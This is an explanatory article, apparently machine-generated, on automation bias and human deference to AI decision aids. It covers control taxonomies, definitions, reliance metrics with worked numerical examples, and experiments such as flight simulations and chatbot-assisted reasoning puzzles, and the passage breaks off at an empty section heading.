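# Automation bias and deference to AI decision aids when there is time to check

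## Two ways of working with an automated system: reviewing its advice and sharing its task

Automation bias is a systematic tendency to give an automated aid's output more weight than the evidence warrants. Much of the early research on it concerned pilots, but the problem now extends to anyone who takes advice from software, including doctors, judges, benefits officials and people who describe a rash to a chatbot. These people make the final decision and often have time to check the advice. Haste can't explain the errors they make when they have that time, but the kind of work they do with the machine may be part of the explanation.

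A radiologist opens a chest scan on which a program has outlined a nodule and labelled it as probably malignant. There is no deadline, so the radiologist can enlarge the image, pull up last year's scan, ask a colleague or return to the case later. The label does not affect the patient's care until the radiologist signs a report. The program is a decision aid, meaning a system that gives a person a recommendation, score or answer and leaves the decision to that person. The radiologist has a supervisory role, which means reviewing the system's output and choosing whether to accept or overrule it, rather than sharing the task with it.

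In shared control, a person and a machine work on the same task at the same time, and both continuously shape the action. For example, a car on a motorway may apply a small torque to the steering wheel whenever it drifts towards the edge of the lane. The driver feels the torque and yields to it or pushes against it, without ever receiving a finished recommendation to review. The front wheels follow the combined force.

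### Sharing control and trading it

The terms "sharing" and "trading" control come from undersea robotics. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how a person could operate the arms and sensors of a remote underwater vehicle with the help of a computer. The person and computer share control when both are active at the same time, as when an operator guides the robot arm by hand while the computer holds one joint steady. They trade control when "at one time the computer is active, at another the human is". For example, an operator might record a few positions, press a button to let the computer unscrew a nut, and press stop to take back control.

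Adaptive cruise control is an everyday example of traded control. The car keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead until the driver brakes and takes over. While the car has the task, the driver supervises. The driver therefore supervises only between periods of manual control, whereas a radiologist with a decision aid supervises throughout the work.

Engineers have since used "shared control" for almost any arrangement in which an imperfect machine needs a person. In *A Topology of Shared Control Systems*, Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018) found little agreement on what the term meant across cars, surgical robots and brain-controlled devices, and proposed a stricter definition. Person and robot must interact at the same time, in a cycle of perceiving and acting, on a dynamic task that either could perform alone under ideal conditions. This excludes traded control, because person and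 robot take turns, and it excludes warning systems and decision aids, because they support only perceiving. It also excludes the stabilisers of high-performance aircraft, because they make corrections too fast for any pilot.

By this definition the radiologist's program is clearly not shared control. But Abbink and colleagues allow that a person and a robot can share a decision or a plan as well as the forces on a wheel. Their example is a wheelchair steered through a brain–machine interface. The user and the chair can share the decision to turn at the next suitable place, provided the chair signals the planned turn early enough for the user to overrule it. Sharing a decision in this way is not far from reviewing the system's advice.

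### Levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank also proposed a ten-level scale of automation. At level 1 the person does everything unaided. At level 2 the computer presents a full set of options, at level 3 a short list, and at level 4 a single recommendation. At level 5 it carries out the recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 upwards the computer acts first, and the levels differ in how much the person learns afterwards, up to level 10, where the computer ignores the person.

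A system can be highly automatic in one part of a job and not at all in another, so a single number can't fully describe its level of automation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split the work into four stages, each with its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They cared about the choice of level because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

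On this model, the radiologist's program scores high on analysis because it finds the nodule by itself. It is at level 4 for choosing, since it shows one recommendation, and at level 1 for carrying out. The steering system is harder to place. It senses and analyses the road automatically and applies torque without anyone's approval, as at level 7, but the driver can cancel the torque by holding the wheel firmly, which is a sort of veto. Often the driver has already made half the correction. The scale ranks how much of a step has passed from person to computer, so it has no level that fits well when both perform the step at once.

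Level 6 is also awkward because it brings speed into a scale of who does what. It differs from level 5 partly in the person's role, which changes from approving to vetoing, and partly in the time limit on the veto.

The idea of levels has nevertheless lasted. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces it from the undersea scale through the 2000 model to the industry's levels of driving automation, and then to AI agents, programs that use tools such as a web browser to carry out multi-step tasks. For agents, it adopts the scheme in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which names each level after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The scheme treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a developer can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before every action.

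### From the control room to the chatbot

Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, divides the field's early history into three fifteen-year phases, starting in 1940. Researchers first studied displays and controls, then modeled the whole human-machine loop, and by the 1970s had turned to computers that aid an operator's decisions or carry them out. The concept of supervisory control, in which a person sets intermediate goals and a machine achieves some of them independently, dates from a 1967 article by Ferrell and Sheridan on remote robots. Aviation became the best-known example of traded control and its problems, including lost skills, misplaced trust, and pilots being unsure what the automation was doing.

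Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic account of these troubles, mainly in industrial plants. A designer who regards people as unreliable automates as much as possible, which leaves the operator to watch the controller and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, which fades without use, and a current picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators may come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the plant is doing. An operator who has to step in at once has no such picture and acts on minimal information.

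Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Drawing on vigilance studies, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy down figures without taking them in.

The more serious irony is that a plant installs a controller because it does the job better than the operator, and then expects the operator to check it. The controller works faster and takes more variables into account, so the operator cannot verify its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this task impossible, because if human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, the operator has no clear standard for picking out the bad ones.

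These arguments depend on timing to very different degrees. Taking over is hard mostly because it has to be done quickly, while staying vigilant is hard because nothing happens for long stretches. The competence argument applies even without time pressure, because an operator with a week to consider one decision would still need some independent way of judging it. Yet Bainbridge ended by remarking that people working without time pressure "can be impressive problem solvers", which suggests that an unhurried reviewer ought to do well.

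Bainbridge also quoted a 1972 observation by Sinaiko that operators were willing to leave most of the responsibility for assignments to the computer when loads were light, but stepped in and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. This fits badly with the idea that people rely on a computer because they are busy. The evidence is weak, since it is one remark about one kind of task and workload is not quite the same as time pressure, but it does show that the link between being rushed and deferring was in doubt from early on.

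Hospitals, courts and welfare offices then adopted decision aids that deal with one case at a time. A pretrial risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing or be arrested again, and a judge decides on release. Legislators have put a good deal of trust in the person who makes the final decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points to Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, which relies on human intervention, and Article 14 of its AI Act, which relies on human oversight. The paper distinguishes a person "in the loop", who approves each decision, from one "on the loop", who monitors and handles exceptions, and one "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Approving each decision gives the most control but is the slowest method, and it turns into rubber-stamping when the volume rises.

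That explanation depends on there being too many cases and too little time for each. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) offers a different explanation for the same offices. A judge, physician, caseworker or recruiter can keep formal authority over a decision while the system redistributes attention, confidence and responsibility, and so shapes the judgement itself. This account does not require time pressure, so it would also apply to an official with one case and plenty of time.

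Because of chatbots, the general public now also reviews advice from automated systems. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) put the number of people who use leading AI systems each week at 700 million or more. Someone who asks a chatbot about a clause in a tenancy agreement may have the whole evening to check the answer, but usually has no legal training and no colleague to ask.

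A user can take different roles with the same AI agent product. Feng and colleagues illustrate their levels with one request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. As an operator, the user searches and reads while the agent suggests queries. A collaborator edits the agent's plan, has the agent read reports, does the data analysis, and can take over the agent's part at any time. A consultant can comment and ask for changes but may be unable to edit the work directly.

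### Role and pace

The usual contrast between a decision aid and shared control treats two differences, role and pace, as one. The radiologist reviews the system's advice, while the driver acts. They also differ in who sets the pace and in how much time they have for each decision.

These parts do not always occur together. A radiologist with no deadline on any single scan may still have a long list to finish before going home, so every extra minute on one patient leaves less time for the next. Bainbridge distinguished decisions "paced by a dynamic system", where outside events set the pace. Time pressure in the strict sense is a limit on the time to view, think or respond that is short enough to impair a person working without the aid. A long list may or may not impose such a limit.

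Crossing role with pace gives four situations:

| | The person reviews the machine's output | The person and the machine act on the task together |
|---|---|---|
| **Unhurried**: the person largely sets the clock, with minutes or days for a decision | A radiologist considers a suggested diagnosis | A writer and an AI agent work on the same document |
| **Hurried**: events set the clock, with seconds or less for a decision | A luggage screener judges software alarms while the belt keeps moving | A driver steers while the car applies torque to the wheel |

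Traded control has no cell of its own, because the person moves between the columns as the task changes hands.

The shared document is the least certain of the four examples. At the collaborator level that Feng and colleagues describe, user and agent work in parallel and may add their findings to a shared document, where the user can change the agent's contributions. A user who stops to read the agent's paragraph and decides whether to keep it is reviewing at that moment, even though the arrangement looks like slow sharing. The definition by Abbink and colleagues would probably exclude this case, because a document is not a dynamic task and neither party feels the other's influence directly, as a driver does through the wheel. Sharing may break up into turns and reviews when it slows down enough. Role and pace would then be separable in theory but only partly in practice, and the cleanest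 test of pace would keep people in the reviewing role and change only the time they have.

Deference means adopting the aid's output in place of one's own judgement, whether or not the output is right. People may defer because they lack time or because of their role. If they defer because they lack time, the luggage screener should defer more than the radiologist, and a longer look at each bag should reduce the screener's deference. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in computational pathology, cites work in which time limits increased dependence on automation and work in which they reduced it. If people defer because of their role, the screener and the radiologist should both defer more than people who perform the task themselves, and giving either of them more time would do little to reduce deference.

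The cause may also be a lack of competence. Bainbridge's argument about competence applies in any cell of the table, because a person who cannot tell good advice from bad gains little from an extra hour with it. Deference can also be warranted, when following the aid leads to better decisions than one's own judgement would. A radiologist who usually follows a program with a better record than radiologists have may be using it well, but counting how often people accept advice would not distinguish that radiologist from a careless one.

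## What automation bias is and how it is measured

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" in the 1990s, in research on pilots and flight simulators. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) starts from the 1998 definition by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, which covers the errors people make when they use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The heuristic, or mental shortcut, is to accept the aid's output as the answer without looking at the rest of the evidence.

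An error of commission is acting on wrong advice from the aid, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because a computer reports a fire in it. An error of omission is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. For example, a pilot may not notice the aircraft drifting off its altitude, even though the altimeter shows it, because the autopilot gave no alert.

The altimeter is essential to the example. Jovchevski and colleagues count someone who follows wrong advice as biased only if a person with the right training for the role could, with reasonable effort, have found evidence against the advice and recognised the conflict. Having time to check is therefore almost part of their definition. They apply it to reports that Israeli military analysts spent only a few seconds on some of the targets proposed by the Lavender system. If the analysts had no time to verify a target, they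 argue, the resulting deaths are due to wrongful use of the system rather than automation bias.

The 1998 definition also includes a cause, the use of a shortcut, and researchers disagree about that cause. The broader definition is safer because it treats the shortcut as only one possible reason for giving an aid too much weight.

### A fallible aid and perfect gauges

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the best-known test of both errors in 1999. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) called it the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without computer help. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the design in detail.

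Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target, which took constant attention. They also watched a map and a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint or a gauge went into the red. There were 100 such events. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could miss events or recommend the wrong response, but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

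The aid stayed silent on six events and gave a wrong directive on six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. When the aid gave a wrong directive, students followed it 3.92 times out of six, or 65%. Only one student resisted every time, and nearly a quarter followed all six. (The discussion in Skitka's report gives the aided group 65% accuracy on the silent events, but its own mean implies 59%, which agrees with the published figure.)

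The aided students still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the unaided group. They gave about 11 more correct responses than the unaided group on the 88 events where the aid was right, and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it was wrong, because the aid led them into errors they would almost never have made alone.

These errors are hard to justify as reasonable bets, because the students knew that the gauges were perfect and the aid was not. But they were busy with a joystick task that never stopped, and a gauge returned to normal after ten seconds if nobody responded. The experiment therefore can't show what people do with time to spare, or whether the errors depend on doing several tasks at once. Jovchevski and colleagues do cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias in single tasks too, such as reading an electrocardiogram.

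Professional pilots also made errors of commission. Aviation Today describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Before the flight, experimenters reminded the pilots of five indicators of an engine fire other than the alerting system's message. When the system falsely reported a fire, nearly all of them shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running.

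### Complacency, anchoring, warranted deference and surrender

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants, whereas automation bias concerns how much weight people give the system's output. The two overlap, and a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey traced both to over-trust. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, found that researchers still disagree about whether to separate them, and used the terms interchangeably.

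Complacency and automation bias can occur separately. A pharmacist who stops looking up drug interactions because the software has caught every dangerous combination for a year is complacent, even on days when the software is right and no error follows. When the software misses a combination, the complacency leads to an error of omission, and both terms apply. A second pharmacist looks up two drugs, reads that they interact, and dispenses them anyway because the software raised no alarm. This pharmacist shows automation bias without complacency, because they checked but still gave the software too much weight.

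Anchoring is the influence of an early piece of information on a later judgement, even when that information is irrelevant. *Stuck on Suggestions*, the pathology study, follows earlier researchers in treating anchoring on a machine's advice as an aspect of automation bias. But people can also anchor on their own first guess, which reduces the influence of the machine's advice. A pathologist who estimates that 20% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, sees an aid's estimate of 40% and settles on 25% may have anchored on the first guess. If the pathologist had seen the aid's estimate before guessing, the anchor would have been 40%.

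One way to separate automation bias from anchoring is to give people the same advice under different labels, since anchoring alone would not explain a difference between labels. Klingbeil and colleagues did this in a 2024 experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues describe. Players looked at a stranger's past choices and decided whether to cooperate with that person. Among players who had judged the stranger very unlikely to cooperate, 6% of the control group cooperated, compared with 44% of those who received advice to cooperate labelled as coming from an AI. Advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect.

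Warranted deference can be hard to tell from automation bias, because even a good aid is sometimes wrong. A novice claims assessor might be right in 70% of cases alone and have an aid that is right in 95%. If each case has two possible answers and their errors are independent, the assessor and the aid will disagree in an average of 32 cases out of 100, and the aid will be right in 28.5 of those, or 89%. It is sensible for the assessor to follow the aid in every disagreement, so a single case in which the assessor dropped a correct answer for a wrong one is not evidence of bias.

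The verdict would change if the claim form gave a date of birth in the future and the aid had obviously relied on it. Even a novice can recognize that the date is impossible, and this provides evidence about the specific case that the 95% average over all cases does not.

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that following a good aid can be biased even when people lack confidence in their own judgement. In their example, a loan officer thinks an applicant with an irregular but legitimate income is probably creditworthy, but is not sure. An AI system scores the applicant as high-risk. The officer knows that the system's data include too few gig workers, but follows the score because the system has usually been right. Jovchevski and colleagues call this biased because the officer had a specific reason to distrust the score, which seems correct. They also require that the decision turn out to be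 wrong, which is less convincing, since the officer would have reasoned just as badly if the applicant had later defaulted.

Shaw and Nave use the newer term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning. The term describes how a person arrives at an answer, regardless of whether the advice was good. Someone who asks a chatbot a tax question and accepts the reply without forming any view has surrendered. This may also be warranted deference if the chatbot is nearly always right about such questions and the person could not have done better. The pharmacist who looked up the interaction and ignored it showed automation bias but did not surrender in this sense, because they did some independent thinking.

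### Over-trust or a mental shortcut

The flight experiment counted errors, but the same error can have different causes. On the shortcut account, people use the aid's output to save the effort of searching for evidence, and they needn't hold any special belief about the machine. On the over-trust account, people believe the aid is more capable than it is and may follow it even after seeing evidence against it.

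The students in the flight experiment underestimated the aid's reliability on average. It correctly notified them of events 94% of the time, but their average estimate was about 81%. This counts against the simplest form of the over-trust account. Defenders of the account could reply that the gauges were perfectly reliable, so anyone who followed the aid when it contradicted a gauge still trusted it too much.

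Aided students' attitudes also predicted their errors. The belief that following the aid improved accuracy correlated at 0.44 with errors of omission and 0.59 with errors of commission. The feeling that the aid let them off-load responsibility correlated at 0.44 and 0.66, respectively. Skitka and colleagues compared this feeling to social loafing, the tendency to work less hard in a group than alone. These correlations are based on 39 people, who answered the questionnaire after the flights, so some may have described their attitudes to fit what they had just done.

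Skitka, Mosier and Burdick favored the shortcut explanation, in which people follow the aid instead of looking for other information. In work published in 2000, they found only a weak link between commission errors and a belief that computers make better decisions, although an earlier experiment of theirs had found a strong one. They attributed the difference to how easy the relevant information was to see. People differ mainly in which source they believe when all the information is in plain view, but mainly in whether they look when it takes work to find. The abstract of *Accountability and automation bias* (2000) attributes omission errors to lapses of vigilance, but commission errors to a combination of causes. If their explanation is right, spare time should reduce use of the shortcut more than it reduces over-trust, because it makes looking easier without changing what people believe.

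Work by Dzindolet and colleagues supports the over-trust account. Before using an automated aid, most participants in a 2002 study expected it to outperform a human assistant by a wide margin. Explaining why the aid might err raised participants' trust in it, even though the experimenters had told them it made twice as many errors as they did.

Researchers can record which information people open to find out whether those who follow wrong advice have looked at the evidence. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) used this method with engineering students who supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a fault occurred, an aid offered a diagnosis. To verify it, a student had to click on two to four readings, each visible for ten seconds. The aid was right until late in the session, when it gave a wrong diagnosis.

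Eighteen students followed the aid's wrong diagnosis. Seven of them had skipped at least some of the necessary checks, as the shortcut account would predict, but the other 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. Students who caught the error spent much longer than usual on the readings that contradicted the diagnosis, while those who missed it spent no extra time on them. Manzey and colleagues concluded that the students who missed the error had probably looked at the readings without taking them in.

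A second experiment, with 88 students, tested this more directly. The researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and asked which readings the student had opened and what those readings showed. The results suggested that people can follow wrong advice because they check incompletely, look at the contradictory information without absorbing it, or absorb it and discount it. The shortcut account explains incomplete checking and perhaps inattentive looking, while over-trust better explains discounting.

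How people explain automation bias affects which remedy they choose. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) object to the word "over-reliance" because it misleads people about the causes and may lead to ineffective fixes such as more training. An instruction to check every reading would not have helped the 11 students who had already done so.

Jovchevski and colleagues build a distinction on the two accounts. Weak automation bias means following an aid without consulting accessible evidence against it, and strong automation bias means following it after attending to such evidence. The weak form fits the students who skipped checks, and the strong form fits anyone who knowingly discounts a reading. The distinction fits less well for the students who tried to verify the diagnosis but never registered that it was wrong.

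### Whether deference is a moral failure

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that weak automation bias in a high-stakes job is a form of negligence, because the person should have looked. They focus mostly on strong automation bias, which they consider wrong for two further reasons: it undermines the person's autonomy and breaches a duty to exercise judgement.

Jovchevski and colleagues first argue that deferring to a program can undermine autonomy by leading people to act against their own beliefs, which many philosophers regard as a failure of self-government. For example, a radiologist sees a lung nodule with irregular, spiky edges in a patient who has smoked heavily and judges that it is probably not benign, but discharges the patient after the program labels it benign. Jovchevski and colleagues admit that this argument applies only if the radiologist is fairly confident. An undecided radiologist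 who sincerely trusts the program more than their own judgment is being consistent when they follow it.

They therefore add that autonomous people must be able to revise their beliefs. One mistake by a generally good program need not lower anyone's trust. But a person who repeatedly abandons correct answers for the program's wrong ones, and never trusts it any less, no longer seems to respond to evidence. A further argument is that if an office requires a long justification for disagreeing with the system and none for agreeing, its staff may stop seeing themselves as entitled to decide.

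The duty to judge comes from the reason for having a person there. When a decision could cost someone their life, the person making it should be able to justify it with reasons about the case, not just by saying that the system is usually right. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that an error made by deferring to the system in this way is morally more troubling than the same error by a machine openly given the authority to decide, because the person's presence was supposed to guarantee that somebody had judged the case.

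When officials defer to a decision aid to protect themselves, Jovchevski and colleagues blame the incentives and do not count the deference as automation bias. They cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, which found that many did not think risk-assessment tools were especially reliable but preferred to use them because doing so lowered their own professional risk.

The argument for a duty to judge for oneself is most persuasive when someone has seen specific evidence against the advice. A general demand for independent judgement has a drawback, since a patient may care more about a correct diagnosis than about who reached it. Jovchevski and colleagues partly allow for this, accepting that deference can be rational when a system reliably and significantly outperforms people on a task that they cannot verify, or could verify only by spending an unreasonable amount of time.

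### Measures of reliance

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2024), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, define trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, meaning following or overriding a recommendation. The two can differ widely, as when judges use a risk score they do not believe in. Asking people how much they trust an aid therefore does not measure deference.

The timing of the advice affects what researchers can learn from people's behaviour. In a sequential design, a person answers, sees the advice and answers again, so researchers can see every change of mind. In a concurrent design, the person sees the case and the advice together and answers once, so researchers can't tell what that person would have decided alone in a given case. Schoeffer and colleagues still concentrate on concurrent designs, because many real decisions work that way and because people in sequential designs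 may anchor on their first answer. Sequential designs also have a drawback for studying people with time to check, because they make everyone think about the case before seeing the advice, which someone using an aid at work may never do.

A negative consultation is a case in which a person changes a correct first judgement to a wrong one after seeing the aid's advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. An estimate counted as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true value, because 25% is the minimum for a type of DNA sequencing. Of the 560 aided estimates, 38 (about 7%) were negative consultations. In another 29, the experts changed a wrong answer to a right one by following the AI. By this measure, these changes did more harm than good, although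 the AI brought the experts' estimates closer to the true values overall.

The 7% probably includes some noise. Few people would give exactly the same estimate for a difficult image two weeks later, so some answers would have crossed the 25% line without any advice. The experiment did not include an unaided repeat of the task, which would have measured how many.

A simpler measure is the share of wrong advice that people follow, which was 65% in the flight experiment. It doesn't require people to answer before they see the advice, but it can count people who would have made the same mistake alone. This hardly affected the flight experiment, because the unaided students almost never made mistakes on the events where the aid failed, but it matters much more in jobs where unaided people often err.

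For numerical estimates, the usual measure is the weight of advice, which shows how far a person moves from a first estimate towards the advice, as a share of the distance between them:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice. It is 0 if they ignore the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely. A pathologist who first estimates 20%, sees advice of 40% and ends at 30% has a weight of advice of 0.5. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites research in which people typically moved only about 30% of the way towards advice.

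The weight on advice at which bias begins depends on how accurate the person and the aid are. If their estimates have independent errors and neither tends to run high or low, the best weight on the advice is V₁ / (V₁ + V₂), where V₁ is the average squared error of the person's estimates and V₂ is that of the aid's. When both are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5. If the aid's typical error is half the person's, V₂ is a quarter of V₁ and the best weight is 0.8. A weight of 0.6 would then be too low, even though it would look like heavy deference.

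The formula is also undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is zero, so it can't measure how advice affects someone who already agrees with it. When the two are close, small changes can produce large values. For example, a person who starts at 39, sees advice of 40 and ends at 44 gets a weight of 5. The weight is below 0 when people move away from the advice and above 1 when they overshoot it. Researchers often replace such values with 0 or 1, which can distort the average.

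One alternative measure divides the distance a person moved from their first estimate by the sum of that distance and the distance between their final estimate and the advice. The score always lies between 0 and 1, but it doesn't show whether the person moved toward the advice or away from it. With a first estimate of 20 and advice of 40, someone who ends at 25 scores 5 / (5 + 15) = 0.25. Someone who moves away from the advice and ends at 10 scores 10 / (10 + 30), which is also 0.25.

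*Stuck on Suggestions* therefore also uses a regression that predicts the expert's final estimate from their first estimate and the AI's advice. The advice had nearly as much influence as the first estimate. Regression avoids the division by zero, but the two influences are hard to separate when the person and the aid use the same information and tend to give similar answers.

### One thousand cases

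None of these measures shows by itself whether a person uses an aid well. Suppose an aid is right in 900 of 1,000 cases with yes/no answers. The person alone is right 80% of the time whether or not the aid is right, so they are right in 720 of the 900 cases the aid gets right and 80 of the 100 it gets wrong. When the two disagree, the person switches to the aid's answer in 60% of the cases where the aid is right and 30% of those where it is wrong.

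| | Cases | Switches to the aid's answer | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right at first | 720 | none | 720 |
| Aid right, person wrong | 180 | 108 | 108 |
| Aid wrong, person right | 80 | 24 | 56 |
| Both wrong | 20 | none | 0 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **132** | **884** |

The final score of 884 is better than the 800 the person would get alone but worse than the aid's 900. Studies could report this person's automation bias as 30%, 2.4% or 44%, depending on the measure. The person gave up a correct answer in 24 of the 80 cases where the person was right and the aid was wrong, which is 30%. Those 24 negative consultations are 2.4% of all cases. The person's final answer is wrong in 44 of the 100 cases where the aid errs, or 44%, but that includes 20 cases the person would have got wrong anyway.

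This person loses most of their points by deferring too little, although all three figures suggest that they defer too much. Someone who always knew which side to take in a disagreement would score 980. This person scores 96 less, losing 24 by switching to wrong answers and 72 by rejecting right ones. Researchers call a tendency to reject good automated advice algorithm aversion, and a study that counts only negative consultations will not detect it.

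Schoeffer and colleagues define complementarity as a person and an aid together doing better than the aid alone. Their accounting implies that this happens when the person overrides the aid correctly more often than wrongly. Here there are 56 correct overrides and 72 wrong ones, so the person and aid together score 884, 16 points below the aid's 900 alone.

The same test gives the switching rates a person would need to beat the aid. If a is the switching rate when the aid is right and b is the rate when it is wrong, the person's final score is 800 + 180a − 80b. To beat the aid's 900, 180a − 80b must exceed 100. If a stays at 60%, b has to fall below 10%. If b stays at 30%, a has to rise above about 69%. A person who switches equally often in both situations can never beat the aid, because 180a − 80b is then 100a, which cannot exceed 100.

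Someone who switches in every disagreement gets 900 cases right, 16 more than originally, but follows all of the aid's wrong advice, which raises the negative consultation rate from 2.4% to 8%. With nothing else to go on, this is the sensible policy, since the aid is right in 180 of the 260 disagreements. To call it biased, an observer would have to show that the cases contained evidence the person could have used to tell the aid's good advice from its bad advice.

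The example assumes that the person's errors are independent of the aid's, which favors the person. In practice, people and aids often make errors on the same cases. If the aid's 100 errors all fell among the 200 cases the person also gets wrong, the person could not correct any of them, and the best possible score would be 900.

Extra time to check could change either switching rate. If it lowered a from 60% to 40% and b from 30% to 20%, the person would give up a third fewer correct answers, but the score would drop from 884 to 856. If it left a at 60% and lowered b from 30% to 5%, the score would rise to 904, just above the aid's own score.

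## Does more time reduce deference? Experiments that vary the clock

Experimenters have tested whether haste causes deference by giving people similar advice but different amounts of time, in tasks involving puzzles, faces, X-rays and tissue images. Hurried people often, but not always, rely more on the aid, and people with plenty of time still follow a lot of wrong advice.

### Reasoning puzzles with a chatbot

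Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, came closest to the situation of someone consulting a chatbot with no deadline. They gave people seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants typed their own answers and could ask ChatGPT for help in a chat window as much as they liked, or not at all. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short rationale either way.

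The first experiment had no time limit. Of its 359 participants, 121 worked alone and 238 had access to the chatbot, which they consulted on just over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it, they gave its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while people with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Those with access were about 12 points more confident on a 100-point scale than people working alone, although the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

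The figure of 79.8% overstates the harm, because people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, and the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones that tempt people anyway. If people who left the chat window closed did as well as those working alone, then people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong solved only about 19% of those puzzles, compared with about 46% alone. By this rough estimate, they gave about 27 fewer right answers per 100 puzzles because of the wrong advice, which is still a large loss for people who could take as long as they wanted. Most of the others who followed the advice would have been wrong without it.

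In the second experiment, Shaw and Nave randomly gave 228 of the 485 participants a 30-second countdown for each puzzle. Everyone had the chatbot for all but one puzzle. The countdown made the task harder. On the puzzle without the chatbot, 32.6% of participants with the countdown found the right answer, compared with 46.9% of those with unlimited time. But people who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often with the countdown (72.3% of the time) as without it (74.6%).

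People followed the chatbot's right answers 67.4% of the time under the countdown, compared with 80.3% without it. Some of them may have opened the chat and then run out of time. Shaw and Nave scored unanswered puzzles as wrong, and may also have counted them as cases of not following the advice. If timeouts explain the whole drop, they affected about 16% of these puzzles. If they were equally common when the chatbot was wrong, hurried people who did answer followed its wrong advice about 86% of the time, compared with 74.6% for people with no limit. This is an extreme case, and Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that the countdown changed how well people told good advice from bad. But the similar overall rates of following wrong advice, 72.3% with the countdown and 74.6% without, could hide some effect of haste.

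Comparing people's answers with and without the chatbot reduces this problem, because timeouts lower both scores. Shaw and Nave did this for people who consulted the chatbot at least twice. When the chatbot was wrong, their odds of a right answer (right answers per wrong answer) were about a quarter of their odds without it. The ratio was 0.25 with unlimited time and 0.28 with the countdown, so wrong advice lowered the odds about as much in both groups.

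The third experiment varied payment and feedback instead of time. Of its 450 participants, 238 earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for people without payment or feedback. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they had not simply become more suspicious of all its answers.

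This looks like a much bigger effect than the clock had, but payment and feedback also made people better at the puzzles. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 64.2% on the puzzle without the chatbot, and from 30.7% to 45.5% when the chatbot was wrong. In relative terms, accuracy was a little under 30% lower with a wrong chatbot than without one in both groups, so the motivated participants lost about the same share of their right answers to bad advice. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, which showed people that the chatbot was often wrong.

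Without that feedback, participants had little reason to expect so many errors. Someone whose usual chatbot is nearly always right about simple arithmetic may be sensible to trust it, but that trust becomes a mistake when an experiment deliberately makes the chatbot wrong half the time. Still, the puzzles were short, everything needed to check the answers was on the screen, and half of the participants in the second experiment had no deadline.

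### When hurried people rely more on the aid

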